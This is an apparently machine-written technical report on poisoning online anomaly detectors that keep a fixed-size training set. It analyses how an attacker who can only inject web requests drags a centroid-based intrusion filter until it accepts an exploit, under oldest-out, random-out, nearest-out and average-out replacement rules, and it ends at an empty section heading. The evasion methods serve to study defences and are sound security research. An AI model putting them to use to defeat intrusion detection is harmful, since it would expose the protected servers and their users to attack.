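# Poisoning learners that keep a fixed-size training set: sliding windows, replacement rules and adversarial data injection

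## How a learner maintains a fixed-size training set, and what an attacker can add to it

In data poisoning, an attacker supplies training examples that push a machine-learning model towards a mistake the attacker wants, such as classifying a harmful input as harmless. Much of the research on poisoning assumes a model trained once on an unchanging dataset. Many deployed systems instead keep learning from a stream of new data but hold only a fixed number of examples, so each new example replaces another. An attacker who can only add data to the stream therefore has some influence over which examples the system discards, as well as over what it learns.

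A filter in front of a web server, for example, inspects each incoming request and blocks those that look like attacks. Older filters match requests against known attack patterns, while others learn what normal requests look like and flag whatever differs. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a very simple filter of the second kind. They drew their experimental data from 145,069 web requests, averaging 489 bytes, that they recorded over ten days at a German research institute. The filter represents each request as a point in a space with one dimension for each possible three-byte sequence. It computes the average c of the normal points and treats a new request as normal if it lies within a distance r of c.

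Such a filter has to discard old data mainly because websites and their traffic change. New pages bring new parameters, and traffic at night differs from traffic at noon. A filter that kept every request would still adapt, but more and more slowly, because after a year one more day of requests hardly moves the average. Kloft and Laskov argue that unlimited memory therefore defeats the purpose of continual updating. Storage is a weaker reason at this scale, since the institute's ten days of requests take up only about 71 megabytes. The amount of stored data becomes a problem sooner on a busy site, or where refitting the model means going through every stored example again.

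Commercial filters also discard old information. According to Fortinet's *ML Based Anomaly Detection*, a page from the manual for its FortiWeb product, the product builds its first model from 400 samples and checks at 1,200 samples whether the patterns have settled. It then keeps collecting samples, discarding outdated patterns and adding new ones. The page is the vendor's own account, and it gives neither a fixed size for the stored set nor an exact rule for what counts as outdated.

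### The update loop

The examples that the learner holds and trains on at a given moment are its working set, and their number n is the window size. Kloft and Laskov assume that the first n requests are all genuine. After that the filter repeats the same steps for every request:

1. A request arrives and the filter converts it into a point x.
2. The point passes or fails the acceptance test, the check a new example must pass before it enters the working set. Here the current model makes the test itself: x passes if its distance from c is at most r.
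3. If x fails, the filter throws it away and nothing changes. If x passes, the filter stores it.
4. One stored example, x_old, leaves, which brings the working set back to n.
5. The filter refits the model. For an average this takes one line: c' = c + (x − x_old)/n.

The formula follows from the definition of an average. Replacing x_old with x changes the sum of the stored points by x − x_old, and the number of points stays at n. The radius r does not change, and Kloft and Laskov give two reasons for fixing it. Operators usually tune this threshold by hand after looking at false alarms, and attackers could also poison a radius learned from the data.

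When the current model is used to decide which examples to accept, each accepted example slightly changes what the filter will accept next. Suppose the filter describes a request only by its length in bytes, and holds five requests of 480, 470, 490, 500 and 505 bytes, in order of arrival. Their average is 489, so with r = 30 the filter accepts lengths from 459 to 519. A request of 515 bytes arrives and passes. If it replaces the oldest request, the one of 480 bytes, the new average is 489 + (515 − 480)/5 = 496, and the filter now accepts lengths from 466 to 526. A request of 525 bytes would now pass and one of 462 bytes would now fail, the reverse of what would have happened before the replacement.

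Acceptance tests can use criteria other than the learner's current model. FortiWeb takes a request as a sample only if the request carried parameters and the server answered it with a normal response code and a text or HTML response. The system studied in *WAPP* (2026), which writes filter rules from live traffic, checks several further conditions. By default, it learns a rule only after seeing evidence from at least 50 source addresses, spread over at least 12 hours. These requirements depend on where and when the data came from, so they do not loosen merely because the model has changed.

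### Which example leaves

Kloft and Laskov define four replacement rules for step 4. Oldest-out discards the example that entered first, which makes the working set a sliding window over the stream of accepted examples. Random-out discards a stored example at random, and nearest-out discards the one most similar to the new example. Average-out subtracts a notional point at the current average instead of a stored example, so x_old = c and the update becomes c' = c + (x − c)/n.

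The keep-everything learner, by contrast, never discards data. This is known in the literature as the "infinite horizon" or "infinite window" case. After i accepted arrivals, its average is taken over n + i points, so the i-th arrival moves the average by (x − c)/(n + i), and each new point has less weight as the set grows. The table shows how each rule handles the 515-byte request.

| Learner | What leaves | What it must store | New average |
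|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest-out | the 480-byte request | all n examples | 496 |
| Random-out | any of the five, with equal chance | all n examples | 491 to 498, 494.2 on average |
| Nearest-out | the 505-byte request | all n examples | 491 |
| Average-out | a notional request of 489 bytes | the average alone | 494.2 |
| Keep-everything | nothing | the average and a count | 493.3 |

The storage column applies to a model that is only an average of its training examples. Other keep-everything learners may need to store every example they have seen.

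The rules also differ in how long a past example keeps its influence. Under oldest-out, an example lasts for exactly n further acceptances. At the institute's average rate of about 14,500 requests a day, a working set of 1,000 would cover roughly 100 minutes if the filter learned from every request, so by midnight it would hold nothing from the afternoon. Under random-out, an example survives k replacements with probability (1 − 1/n)^k, and some last much longer than others. Average-out multiplies the weight of every past example by that same factor, which never reaches zero. Under nearest-out, an example leaves only when it is the closest match to a new one, regardless of its age, so a rare kind of request can stay in the working set indefinitely. This makes the rule attractive to someone who wants a varied working set.

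### Training once on a fixed dataset

One-shot training fits a model once on a fixed dataset, which people can check before training and which does not change afterwards. An attacker can poison that dataset too, and in the usual model of this attack he also adds points. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) counts them in the standard way. The attacker adds n_p poisoned points to n_tr clean ones, all of which remain, so the training set grows to n_tr + n_p and the poisoned fraction is n_p/(n_tr + n_p).

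Whether a small fraction of poisoned data does harm depends heavily on the model. *WAPP* reports a pilot experiment that added eight poisoned records to 800 clean ones from a login field, with the system's protective filtering switched off. The resulting rule admitted nine-tenths of the attack inputs. Eight more points would barely change an average over 800, but a single record can change a list of permitted characters. One-shot training therefore does not guarantee safety, but it lets the defender inspect the whole dataset before anything depends on it and forces the attacker to act before training starts.

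*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) builds on that second difference. Its static attacker corrupts part of a dataset and cannot act again. Its dynamic attacker is adaptive, watching the learner after each update and choosing the next point in response. Continual updating makes this possible even if the learner keeps all its data. Replacement also removes old data, so a fair comparison has to separate the effect of that removal from the effect of the attacker's adaptation.

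### What the attacker can and cannot do

An injection attack is poisoning by someone who can add examples to the stream but cannot edit or delete stored ones. Borrowing terms from file permissions, Kloft and Laskov say the attacker has "append" permission but not "write" permission. In their shorter paper, *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010), the attacker can read traffic on its way to the server and send his own requests, but has no write access to the machine.

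An injection attacker has to get every point through the acceptance test. Write access to the working set would make most of the problem trivial, because he could insert his attack request directly, delete points that hindered the attack, or overwrite the average. If he only injects data and sends the exploit he eventually wants to use, the filter rejects it and does not train on it. *WAPP* leaves already blocked requests out of its poisoning experiments for the same reason. He therefore sends requests that the filter currently accepts and that make it slightly more likely to accept the exploit later. These also have to be real requests. An ideal point in the space of byte sequences may match no request that anyone could write, and Kloft and Laskov had to use approximations in their attacks.

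Replacement gives part of the missing permission back, because every accepted point now does two things. Splitting the update makes them visible:

c' − c = (x − c)/n + (c − x_old)/n

The first term is the effect of adding the new point, and the second is the effect of removing the old one. Suppose an attacker sent the 515-byte request from the earlier example to raise the average. Adding it raises the average by 26/5 = 5.2 bytes. If the 470-byte request is then removed, the average rises by another 3.8 bytes, because that request was below the average. If the 505-byte request is removed instead, the average falls by 3.2 bytes. The replacement rule therefore determines whether eviction helps or hinders the attacker.

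The replacement rule also determines how much control an attacker has over which example is removed. Under oldest-out, he can work out which example will be removed next if he has followed the stream, but random-out prevents this. Under nearest-out, he can remove a chosen example by adding a point closer to it than to any other stored example, provided the point still passes the acceptance test. Average-out slightly reduces the weight of every earlier example, so he can't single one out.

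Counting records shows the same effect without any geometry. At the highest dose in its pilot experiment, *WAPP* added 200 poisoned records to 800 clean ones, so 20% of the dataset was poisoned. If those 200 had instead entered a working set fixed at 800, each evicting a genuine record, 600 genuine records would have remained and the poisoned share would have been 25%. The gap widens as the attack continues. After 800 such injections, the growing dataset would be half poisoned, while the fixed one would contain no genuine records.

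That arithmetic is a worst case because it assumes that no genuine requests arrive in the meantime and that the attacker never evicts his own earlier points. In live traffic, genuine requests evict some of the poison, and the attacker's new points evict some of his old ones. Under oldest-out, an injected request stays in the training set no longer than any other. Still, the loss of old genuine data is a large part of why Kloft and Laskov found replacement so easy to exploit when the attacker supplies everything that arrives.

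### How the attackers differ

Published attacks on updating learners make different assumptions about the attacker, and their results need to be read with those assumptions in mind. Kloft and Laskov assume an attacker who knows the algorithm, the training data and the exact state of the model throughout. They justify this with the principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its workings secret, and add that anyone who can monitor the traffic can train a similar model. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) compares uninformed, locally informed and globally informed attackers on a network-traffic detector. Full knowledge is the right assumption for a guarantee, since a defence that holds against an attacker who sees everything also holds against one who sees less. It is a weaker basis for claiming that an attack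 would work in practice.

The attacker's share of the stream, ν, is the fraction of arriving examples that the attacker supplies. It is 1 when every example comes from the attacker, and it may be tiny on a popular website. Bose and colleagues model ν as a fixed probability that each arriving example is poisoned, as when a small part of a large user population is hostile.

The total number of points the attacker can send also limits how much of the training set he can replace. With 100 accepted requests, he can replace at most a tenth of a working set of 1,000, however large his share of the traffic while he sends them. Timing matters too. *WAPP* distinguishes short bursts, steady streams, slow traffic and repeated waves. If a small window drops its oldest points first, a burst could replace all its contents in minutes, but the same burst would fail a test that requires 12 hours of evidence.

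*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goal. It separates attacks that get harmful input accepted from attacks that get legitimate input blocked, and attacks on one chosen target from attacks that cause general damage. Its example of getting harmful input accepted is a spammer who knows that a mail filter retrains periodically on new messages. Before his campaign, he sends harmless mail containing the words of the coming advertisement in a different order, so that the filter learns to associate them with ordinary mail. The filter must retrain before the campaign begins. If it keeps a fixed-size training set, the campaign must also start before newer messages replace his preparatory ones.

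General damage can require less injected data. Nelson attacked the spam filter SpamBayes with messages built from large word lists, so that it began to treat ordinary mail as spam. Adding 101 of them to a training set of 10,000 messages, about 1%, made the filter unusable. The success of his attacks on a single chosen email depended on how many of its words the attacker could guess in advance.

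## A centroid anomaly detector fed only by the attacker: the replacement rules compared

The web filter that Kloft and Laskov studied is simple enough that we can calculate how many requests an attacker must send to defeat it. The filter accepts requests within a radius r of the average c, and the attacker wants it to accept an exploit A, a harmful request that currently lies outside that region. The calculation assumes that every request arriving after the attack begins comes from the attacker. This is the worst case for the defender, since genuine traffic would pull the average back and make the attack much harder. The assumption also isolates the effect of the replacement rule.

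Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress by the relative displacement D:

D = (c_i − c_0)·a / r

Here c_0 is the average before the attack, c_i is the average after i accepted attack requests, and a is the unit vector pointing from c_0 towards A. The dot product measures only movement in the direction of the exploit, and dividing by r expresses that movement in radii. An exploit that starts D radii outside the accepted region is accepted once the average has moved D radii towards it.

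The small filter from the earlier example measures only a request's length. It stores five requests with an average of 489 bytes, and r = 30. An exploit of 609 bytes lies 120 bytes, or four radii, from the average, which is three radii beyond the edge. The attacker therefore needs D = 3, so the average must rise by 90 bytes to 579.

### The best single request

Any request that passes the acceptance test has the form x = c + b, where b is no longer than r. If the filter removes nothing, or removes only a notional point at its own average, the average moves by b divided by the number of points. The useful part of that movement is the component of b that points at the exploit. It is largest when b points straight at the exploit and has the full length r, so the best request is

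x = c + r·a

The attacker sends a request at the point on the edge of the accepted region nearest to the exploit. When the filter learns from this request, the average and the edge both move slightly, and the attacker sends another request at the new edge.

Kloft and Laskov call a strategy greedy-optimal if it gains as much as possible at each step. Against the keep-everything and average-out learners, such a strategy is also the best over the whole attack, which isn't true of greedy strategies in general. Under those two rules, what a request gains doesn't depend on where the attacker put his earlier ones, so he can't gain more later by accepting less now.

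### A learner that keeps everything

In *Bounding an Attack's Complexity for a Simple Learning Model* (2006), Nelson and Joseph solved the case where the detector keeps all its training data. In *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (2019), Joseph, Nelson and colleagues trace the problem to the design of virus and intrusion detectors. Nelson recalls in his dissertation that he and his colleagues had built an email virus detector without considering that an attacker might contaminate its training data. He analysed a sphere around an average because it was easier than the detector's more complicated model of normal email. He hoped to extend the analysis to that model later, but in 2010 he reported that nobody had yet done so.

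Kloft and Laskov give a shorter proof. Starting from n genuine points, the k-th attack point moves the average by r/(n + k). Adding up the steps gives

D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The inequality holds because the sum is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n and n + i. Solving for the number of attack points gives

i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

The number of requests needed therefore grows exponentially with distance. With n = 1,000, moving the average by one radius takes about 1,718 requests, two radii take 6,389 and three take 19,086. Each further radius multiplies the size of the whole training set by about 2.72, because the attacker has to outweigh his own earlier requests as well as the genuine ones.

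Nelson's original version also covers a learner that retrains only T times during the attack, taking in a batch of new points each time. He showed that dividing the attack points among the batches is the same problem as stacking blocks so that they lean out as far as possible over the edge of a table. The best division makes the training set grow by the same factor at every retraining, and the attacker then needs at least

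M ≥ n(1 − D/T)^(−T) − n

points, with D again measured in radii. For n = 1,000 and D = 3, this comes to about 20,000 points over 100 retrainings and 34,400 over ten. With only four retrainings it reaches 255,000, and with three the attack is impossible, since a single retraining always moves the average by less than one radius. Infrequent retraining thus protects a learner that keeps everything.

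Nelson called the bound a positive result but acknowledged that the same resistance makes the filter slow to follow genuine change. He also considered the retraining policy unrealistic, along with the assumption that the attacker supplies all the data.

### Average-out and random-out

Average-out differs from the keep-everything learner in one respect: the divisor stays at n. The best request is still c + r·a, and every one of them moves the average by r/n, however many the attacker has already sent. After i requests,

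D = i/n

This result is exact, and it means that the number of requests the attacker needs grows linearly with distance instead of exponentially. Moving the centroid three radii now takes 3,000 requests instead of 19,086, and each further radius takes another 1,000. Kloft and Laskov concluded that such a learner "cannot be considered secure".

In the five-request example, the attacker first sends a request of 519 bytes, which raises the average from 489 to 495. The filter now accepts lengths up to 525, so he sends 525 and the average becomes 501. Each request adds six bytes to the average, and after fifteen of them it reaches 579 and the exploit gets through. If the learner kept every request, starting from the same five, the first attack request would raise the average by five bytes, the second by about 4.3, and each later one by less. The attacker would then need 106 requests, assuming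 lengths could be fractions of a byte.

Random-out removes a stored point chosen at random, so the expected position of the removed point is the mean of the stored points, c. The expected movement at each step is therefore the same r/n. In their longer 2010 report, Kloft and Laskov state as a separate theorem that the expected value of D after i requests is i/n.

Individual attacks stay close to the expected result because the random removals move the average forwards about as often as backwards, and over thousands of steps these movements largely cancel. For n = 1,000 and 3,000 attack requests, a direct calculation of the variance gives a typical deviation of about 0.05 radii around D = 3. So although the attacker can't know which request random eviction will remove, he doesn't need to. The result is different when the learner also admits new points at random and ever more rarely, as in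 reservoir sampling.

### Oldest-out and the age of the stored data

Oldest-out is the ordinary sliding window, and it receives the least attention in the published analysis. Kloft and Laskov say only that it "can also be handled similarly" to average-out, because in both cases the attacker knows in advance which point will leave. In their 2010 report, they add that the pessimistic result "remains valid". They give no formula in either version. The calculation below, which is new to this report, shows that the attacker's progress under oldest-out is also linear in the long run, but about twice as fast as under average-out.

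Suppose the attack has been running long enough for the average to advance at a steady speed of v per accepted request. The attacker placed every stored point a distance r ahead of the average as it was at the time. A point that entered s requests ago therefore now lies at c − v·s + r along the line of attack. The stored points must average out to c, so the mean of −v·s + r must be zero:

v × (mean age of the stored points) = r

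A point's age is the number of requests accepted since it entered. Under random-out, the mean age is n, because each stored point has a 1/n chance of leaving at every step. Under average-out, old points fade at the same rate, so their weighted mean age is also n. Both rules give a speed of one radius per n requests, in agreement with Kloft and Laskov's theorems. Under oldest-out, the ages run evenly from 1 to n, so the mean is (n + 1)/2 and the speed is almost two radii per n requests. A keep-everything learner never reaches a steady speed, because the mean age of its data keeps rising.

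The doubling under oldest-out happens because removing the oldest point moves the average forward by r/n, exactly as much as adding the new point does. The oldest point was r ahead of the average when it entered, but the average has since advanced by 2r, so the point is now r behind. Under average-out the removal doesn't move the average, and under random-out its expected effect is zero.

This describes steady motion, and at the start of an attack the window still holds genuine requests. Write t for i/n, the number of windows' worth of requests that the attacker has sent, and assume that the outgoing genuine requests lie on average at the original centre. While they are leaving, each step adds (D + 1)/n to D, which gives

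D = e^t − 1 for t up to 1

After one full window D is about 1.72. The attacker's own early requests then begin to leave, and these lie further forward than the genuine ones did, so their removal helps him less. For the second window the solution is

D = −1 + (e − (t − 1))·e^(t−1) for t from 1 to 2

D is about 3.67 at t = 2 and stays close to 2t − 1/3 after that. It reaches 3 at t ≈ 1.67, or after about 1,670 requests when n = 1,000.

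| Learner, n = 1,000 | Requests for D = 0.18 | Requests for D = 1 | Requests for D = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-everything | 197 | 1,718 | 19,086 |
| Average-out, and random-out in expectation | 180 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Oldest-out | 166 | 693 | 1,670 |

In the byte-length example, where the window is tiny, oldest-out needs ten requests to admit the 609-byte exploit, against fifteen for average-out.

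Mean age also determines how well a filter follows genuine change, so average-out is not simply the safer choice. If normal traffic drifts steadily at a speed u, the average of the stored requests lags behind it by u times their mean age. The filter keeps accepting normal traffic only while that lag is less than r. The fastest genuine drift it can follow is therefore r divided by the mean age, which is also the speed at which an attacker can drag it. An oldest-out window of 1,000 requests adapts about twice as fast as an average-out learner with n = 1,000, but an attacker can also drag it about twice as fast. If the defender doubles the window to 2,000, the two learners have nearly the same mean age. Dragging the centroid three radii then takes about 3,340 requests under oldest-out, slightly more than the 3,000 under average-out.

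With a large n, every version of the attack needs more requests, and Kloft and Laskov suggest it as a compromise. It also makes the detector adapt more slowly. Updating less often helps only a little. If a filter with a sliding window of 1,000 retrains once per 1,000 accepted requests, the attacker can fill the whole window with copies of the best request before each retraining. Each retraining then moves the average by exactly one radius, which is half the speed he would get from updates after every request but still linear. For D = 3 he needs only three retrainings, too few for the attack to succeed against a learner that keeps everything.

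### Nearest-out

Nearest-out looks like a better defence, because adding a point evicts its closest neighbour. If an attacker sends a request at the forward edge of the accepted region, it will usually replace another request already near that edge, so the average hardly moves. Repeating this gains even less, since each new request replaces his last one. Kloft and Laskov therefore looked for a better attack on this rule.

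They begin by dividing the space into Voronoi cells. The Voronoi cell of a stored point x_j is the region closer to x_j than to any other stored point, so a new request that falls in this cell evicts x_j. The average then moves by (x − x_j)/n. The attacker wants the new request to be as far ahead of the one it evicts as possible, without leaving the cell or the accepted region. For each stored point x_j he solves the problem

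maximise (x − x_j)·a

subject to 2(x_k − x_j)·x ≤ x_k·x_k − x_j·x_j for every other stored point x_k, and ‖x − c‖ ≤ r

The first set of conditions requires x to be at least as close to x_j as to each x_k. These conditions come from squaring both distances and cancelling the term x·x, which leaves a flat boundary between each pair of points. The last condition is the acceptance test, which has a single curved boundary. Standard optimisation software can solve problems of this kind efficiently. The attacker then compares the best points from all n cells and sends the one with the largest gain, which usually lies in a corner of its cell. The process repeats with the updated working set.

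In the one-dimensional byte-length example, the stored lengths are 470, 480, 490, 500 and 505, and the filter accepts lengths from 459 to 519. The 505-byte request's cell covers all lengths above 502.5, so the attacker can send 519 to evict it and add 14 bytes to the sum. Replacing any other request would add at most five. The average rises by 2.8 bytes, compared with six under average-out. Replacing the longest request again would now gain little, but a gap has opened between 500 and 519. He next sends 509, which is closer to 500 than to 519, and the average rises by another 1.8 bytes. After that he can send 499 to evict the 490-byte request. The stored requests move up one after another, each into the gap left by the one above it, and no single step gains much.

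Some stored points can also become what Kloft and Laskov call "immune". If the accepted region moves so far that it no longer overlaps a point's Voronoi cell, no request that passes the test can evict that point. In the example, the 470-byte request's cell covers all lengths below 475 bytes. Once the average passes 505, the filter accepts nothing shorter than 475 bytes, so the 470-byte request stays in the working set while the attack goes on and holds the average back. One such point out of a hundred slows the attack only slightly, but if half the working set became immune at the original centre, the average could never move more than one radius. The attacker therefore looks ahead at each step. If his best request would leave some cell entirely outside the accepted region, he gives up that gain and evicts that cell's point first.

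This strategy is greedy, meaning that it maximises the gain of one step only. Kloft and Laskov found the best sequence of steps too hard to analyse, so they tested the greedy strategy by simulation. They drew a working set of 100 points from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in 2 to 100 dimensions. They set the radius to give an expected false-alarm rate of at most one in a thousand, chose a random attack direction, and ran 500 attack steps, enough to replace the working set five times. They averaged the results over ten runs.

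The displacement grew linearly in every case, with a slope that rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of dimensions. In few dimensions the attacker progressed slowly, and the final displacement was comparable to that of a learner that keeps everything, whose bound after 500 steps is ln 6, or about 1.8 radii. In many dimensions, where most real detectors work, nearest-out became less secure than average-out, even though it had looked like the most protective rule. Under average-out, 500 steps move the centroid by five radii.

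Kloft and Laskov explain the trend with an argument about volume. Treat each Voronoi cell as a ball of radius ρ, and suppose that n such balls tightly fill the accepted region, a ball of radius r. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to its radius raised to the power d, so n·ρ^d ≈ r^d, and therefore

ρ ≈ r·n^(−1/d)

The attacker can move one stored point by about ρ at each step, which moves the average by ρ/n. With n = 100, ρ is 0.1r in two dimensions, 0.56r in eight, and 0.95r in a hundred. The ratio rises because a hundred discs in a plane have to be much smaller than the disc that holds them, but a hundred balls in a hundred dimensions can be almost as large as the region. In high dimensions, the cells therefore no longer confine the attacker, who can send a request that is far ahead of a stored point but still closer to it than to any other.

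The argument is only approximate, as its authors acknowledge, and it cannot explain how nearest-out became worse than average-out, because the estimated speed approaches one radius per n requests but never exceeds it. In their shorter 2010 paper, Kloft and Laskov wrote only that nearest-out "approaches" the insecurity of average-out in high dimensions, whereas both longer versions describe it as even less secure.

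A likely reason is that nearest-out lets the attacker choose which stored point is removed. Random points in many dimensions are nearly equidistant from one another, so a small sideways adjustment to a request can change which stored point is nearest. The attacker can then send a request close to the forward edge and still evict a point behind the average. He gains from both the addition and the removal, as he does under oldest-out. The mean-age calculation supports this explanation. No accepted point can enter more than r ahead of the average, so a steady speed above r/n requires the stored points to have a mean age below n. The attacker must therefore be removing old points faster than random removal would.

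Adding dimensions stops helping the attacker once there are more dimensions than stored points. Kloft and Laskov prove that there is always an optimal attack request in the space spanned by the n stored points and the direction of attack, which has at most n + 1 dimensions.

### The attack on real web requests

A filter that counts three-byte sequences works in a space of 256³, or nearly 17 million, dimensions. But Kloft and Laskov found that in random sets of 1,000 requests from the institute's traffic, about 250 directions accounted for 99% of the variation. That is still large compared with a typical working set, so nearest-out should give the filter little protection.

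They tested the attack only on nearest-out because they considered the other rules trivial to defeat. In each test they drew 250 genuine requests, calculated their average and set the radius to give a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand on those requests. They then picked one attack from each of 20 exploit classes, taken from the security-testing toolkit Metasploit, and sent poisoned requests until the filter accepted the attack.

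Turning an ideal point into a request took several compromises. The filter scales every request's feature vector to the same length, so that long requests don't look abnormal just for being long. The attacker's points must have that length too, so Kloft and Laskov had to adjust each calculated solution to fit and discard those that no longer met the other conditions. They also needed an actual string of bytes. Finding the string that best matches a given set of three-byte counts is computationally intractable in general, but the best attack point is a mixture of stored requests and the exploit, so they could approximate it by joining copies of real requests in roughly the right proportions. This makes the requests long, which could attract attention. To keep the server from reacting to the added content, the attacker can put it in the body of a type of request that normally has none, or in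 a custom header that the server ignores.

All 20 attacks succeeded after overwriting between 2% and 35% of the working set, or between 5 and about 88 of its 250 stored requests. A straight line fitted through the 20 results had about half the slope predicted for average-out, and Kloft and Laskov attribute the difference to their approximations. The assumption that only the attacker sends requests is more realistic for such a short attack than for a long one. Genuine requests reached the institute about once every six seconds on average, so very few would have arrived while an attacker sent 88 requests within a few seconds, provided that the filter updated after each request.

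The experiment shows that the attack is practical, but it provides less evidence about whether the number of requests an attacker needs grows linearly or exponentially with the distance the centroid must move. Each exploit contributed one point to the fitted line, recorded when it succeeded, and none needed more requests than 35% of the window size. Kloft and Laskov note that over this range the logarithmic curve for the keep-everything learner is also almost straight. At 35% of the window size, the centroid would have moved 0.35 radii under average-out and at most 0.30 under a keep-everything learner.

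The exploits also lay close to the accepted region. In a separate measurement with 1,000 training requests, Kloft and Laskov found typical distances from its edge of 0.058 to 0.179 radii, depending on the class of exploit. At half the speed of average-out, an attacker would need about 36% of a window to cover 0.179 radii, close to the highest figure in the nearest-out test. At such distances the choice of replacement rule makes little difference. For D = 0.18 and n = 1,000, the attacker needs 166 requests under oldest-out and 197 against a learner that never discards anything.

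Long memory therefore protects this filter only against exploits that look very different from normal traffic. For the exploits in the test, the size of the accepted region mattered more. The radius was large enough to accept almost every genuine request, so it already covered most of the distance from the centre to an exploit. If the radius were halved, an exploit 0.18 radii outside the edge would lie 1.36 of the new radii outside it. The attacker would then need about 2,900 requests against the keep-everything learner and 1,360 against average-out, but the filter would also reject far more of the institute's genuine traffic.

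## The same detector when most of the data are genuine, and the comparison with one-shot training

Genuine requests keep arriving at a working web server during an attack, which the calculations so far have left out. Each one that the filter accepts moves the average back towards normal traffic. In Kloft and Laskov's model, each arriving request independently comes from the attacker with probability ν, his share of the stream, and is otherwise genuine. The genuine requests have the original centre as their mean, and in the simplest version the filter accepts all of them. The analysis covers the average-out rule.

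### Where the average stops moving

The attacker's best request is still the one at the edge of the accepted region nearest to the exploit, and it still moves the average forward by 1/n radii. A genuine request lies, on average, at the original centre, which is now D radii behind. It therefore moves the average back by D/n radii. Weighting the two effects by how often they occur gives the expected change per arrival:

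[ν − (1 − ν)D] / n

At first D is zero and the average advances by ν/n per arrival. As D grows, genuine requests pull harder, while the attacker's push stays the same. The two cancel when

D = ν/(1 − ν)

Solving the equation from the start of the attack gives the expected displacement after i arrivals:

E(D) = ν/(1 − ν) × [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i]

The expression in square brackets is less than one, so the expected displacement never exceeds ν/(1 − ν). Here i counts every arriving request, including the genuine ones. In the full-control formulas every arrival was an attack request, so comparing the two counts requires converting one of them first.

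The cap has a simple meaning, because ν/(1 − ν) is the number of attack requests per genuine request. An attacker who sends one request for every ten genuine ones can move the average by a tenth of a radius at most. To move it a whole radius, he has to match the genuine traffic. Turning the formula round gives the smallest share that can reach a given displacement:

ν ≥ D/(1 + D)

The 609-byte exploit in the byte-length example needs D = 3, so the attacker would have to supply three quarters of the requests. Kloft and Laskov conclude that with a smaller share the attack "fails even with infinite effort". (The journal version prints the inequality in this condition the wrong way round.) The cap does not depend on the window size n, so a larger window delays the attacker but does not reduce how far he can eventually get.

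A simulation with ν = 0.05, a window of 100,000 and 500,000 arrivals followed the predicted curve closely. This mainly confirms the algebra, since the simulation makes the same assumptions. The cap limits only the expected displacement, and the actual displacement varies above and below it by chance. For n = 1,000 and ν = 0.15, a direct calculation from the model gives a typical deviation of about 0.010 radii around the cap of 0.176 if genuine requests vary little in the direction of the exploit. The deviation could be as high as 0.025 if they vary as much as the model allows. The attacker needs the average to be far enough forward only once, so an exploit just beyond the cap could still succeed. With a window of 100,000 the deviations are a tenth as large, so the simulation barely shows them.

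Oldest-out and random-out lead to the same cap. Once the average has settled, a fraction ν of the stored points are the attacker's and lie one radius ahead of it, while the rest average out to the original centre. The average's displacement D therefore satisfies D = ν(D + 1), which again gives ν/(1 − ν). This argument works only if the rule ignores the content of the example it removes. Under nearest-out, genuine requests tend to evict other genuine requests, and the attacker can choose to evict them too, so his points could fill more of the working set than his share of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov leave nearest-out aside because its rate of progress differed from average-out's only by a constant factor, but they had established this for an attacker who supplies every new point.

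### When the filter rejects genuine requests

As the accepted region moves towards the exploit, some genuine requests on the opposite side fall outside it. The filter discards them, so they no longer pull the average back, and the attacker's share of accepted requests rises.

The byte-length filter shows how much this can matter. Suppose its genuine traffic consists in equal parts of requests of 470, 480, 490, 500 and 505 bytes, and the window is large enough that chance has little effect. With a share of 30%, the attacker should be able to raise the average from 489 to about 502 bytes. But once the average passes 500, the filter starts rejecting the 470-byte requests, and the average keeps rising until it settles at about 510. With a share of 31%, the average passes 510 as well, the filter also rejects the 480-byte requests, and the remaining genuine requests are too few and too close to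 the average to stop it rising. Once the average passes 535 bytes, the filter rejects all genuine traffic and the attacker has full control. According to the cap formula, the attacker needs a 75% share to get the 609-byte exploit accepted, but in this example 31% is enough.

Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit α on the false-alarm rate, the fraction of genuine requests that the filter rejects. If the rate exceeds α, the defender assumes an attack and restores a safe state. In the byte-length example, any limit below 20% would stop the attack when the average passed 500, at a displacement of 0.37 radii.

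The limit changes the earlier calculation in two ways. The filter may lose up to a fraction α of the genuine requests that pull the average back. The genuine requests that still pass may also lean towards the exploit, because the missing ones lay on the far side, and this lean is worth at most α radii. The expected change per arrival is then at most

[ν + α(1 − ν) − (1 − ν)(1 − α)D] / n

which gives the new cap

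D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

When α = 0, this equals the old cap. For ν = 0.15 and α = 0.005, the cap rises only from 0.176 to 0.182. The relative effect is larger for a weaker attacker. At ν = 0.05, α = 0.01 raises the cap from 0.053 to 0.063.

The proof assumes that genuine traffic spreads symmetrically towards and away from the exploit, and that the average returns to its clean starting point whenever false alarms exceed the limit. For practical use, Kloft and Laskov propose a weaker response, switching updating off. A frozen filter keeps the displacement it had when updating stopped and continues to accept everything it accepted then. In the theorem, those cases count as zero displacement, so the result does not directly cover a filter that only freezes.

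α is also hard to choose. If it is too low, the filter hardly ever updates, and if it is too high, the attack goes unnoticed. Kloft and Laskov ran attacks with various shares of attack data and measured false alarms on 500 held-out genuine requests. They took the highest rate over 10,000 arrivals and ten runs, and settled on α = 0.005, five times the filter's starting rate. The measurement is coarse, because that rate amounts to two and a half rejections in 500 requests.

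An operator has no such set of known genuine requests unless someone assembles one. The paper suggests holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate, and only then letting the filter learn from it. At the institute's traffic level, a rate of 0.005 would mean about 72 wrongly rejected requests a day, which someone would have to tell apart from real attacks. A website redesign would also raise the false-alarm rate, and the limit would then stop the filter from updating just when it needed to. An attacker could also trigger the limit to keep the model out of date.

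### Critical shares for real exploits

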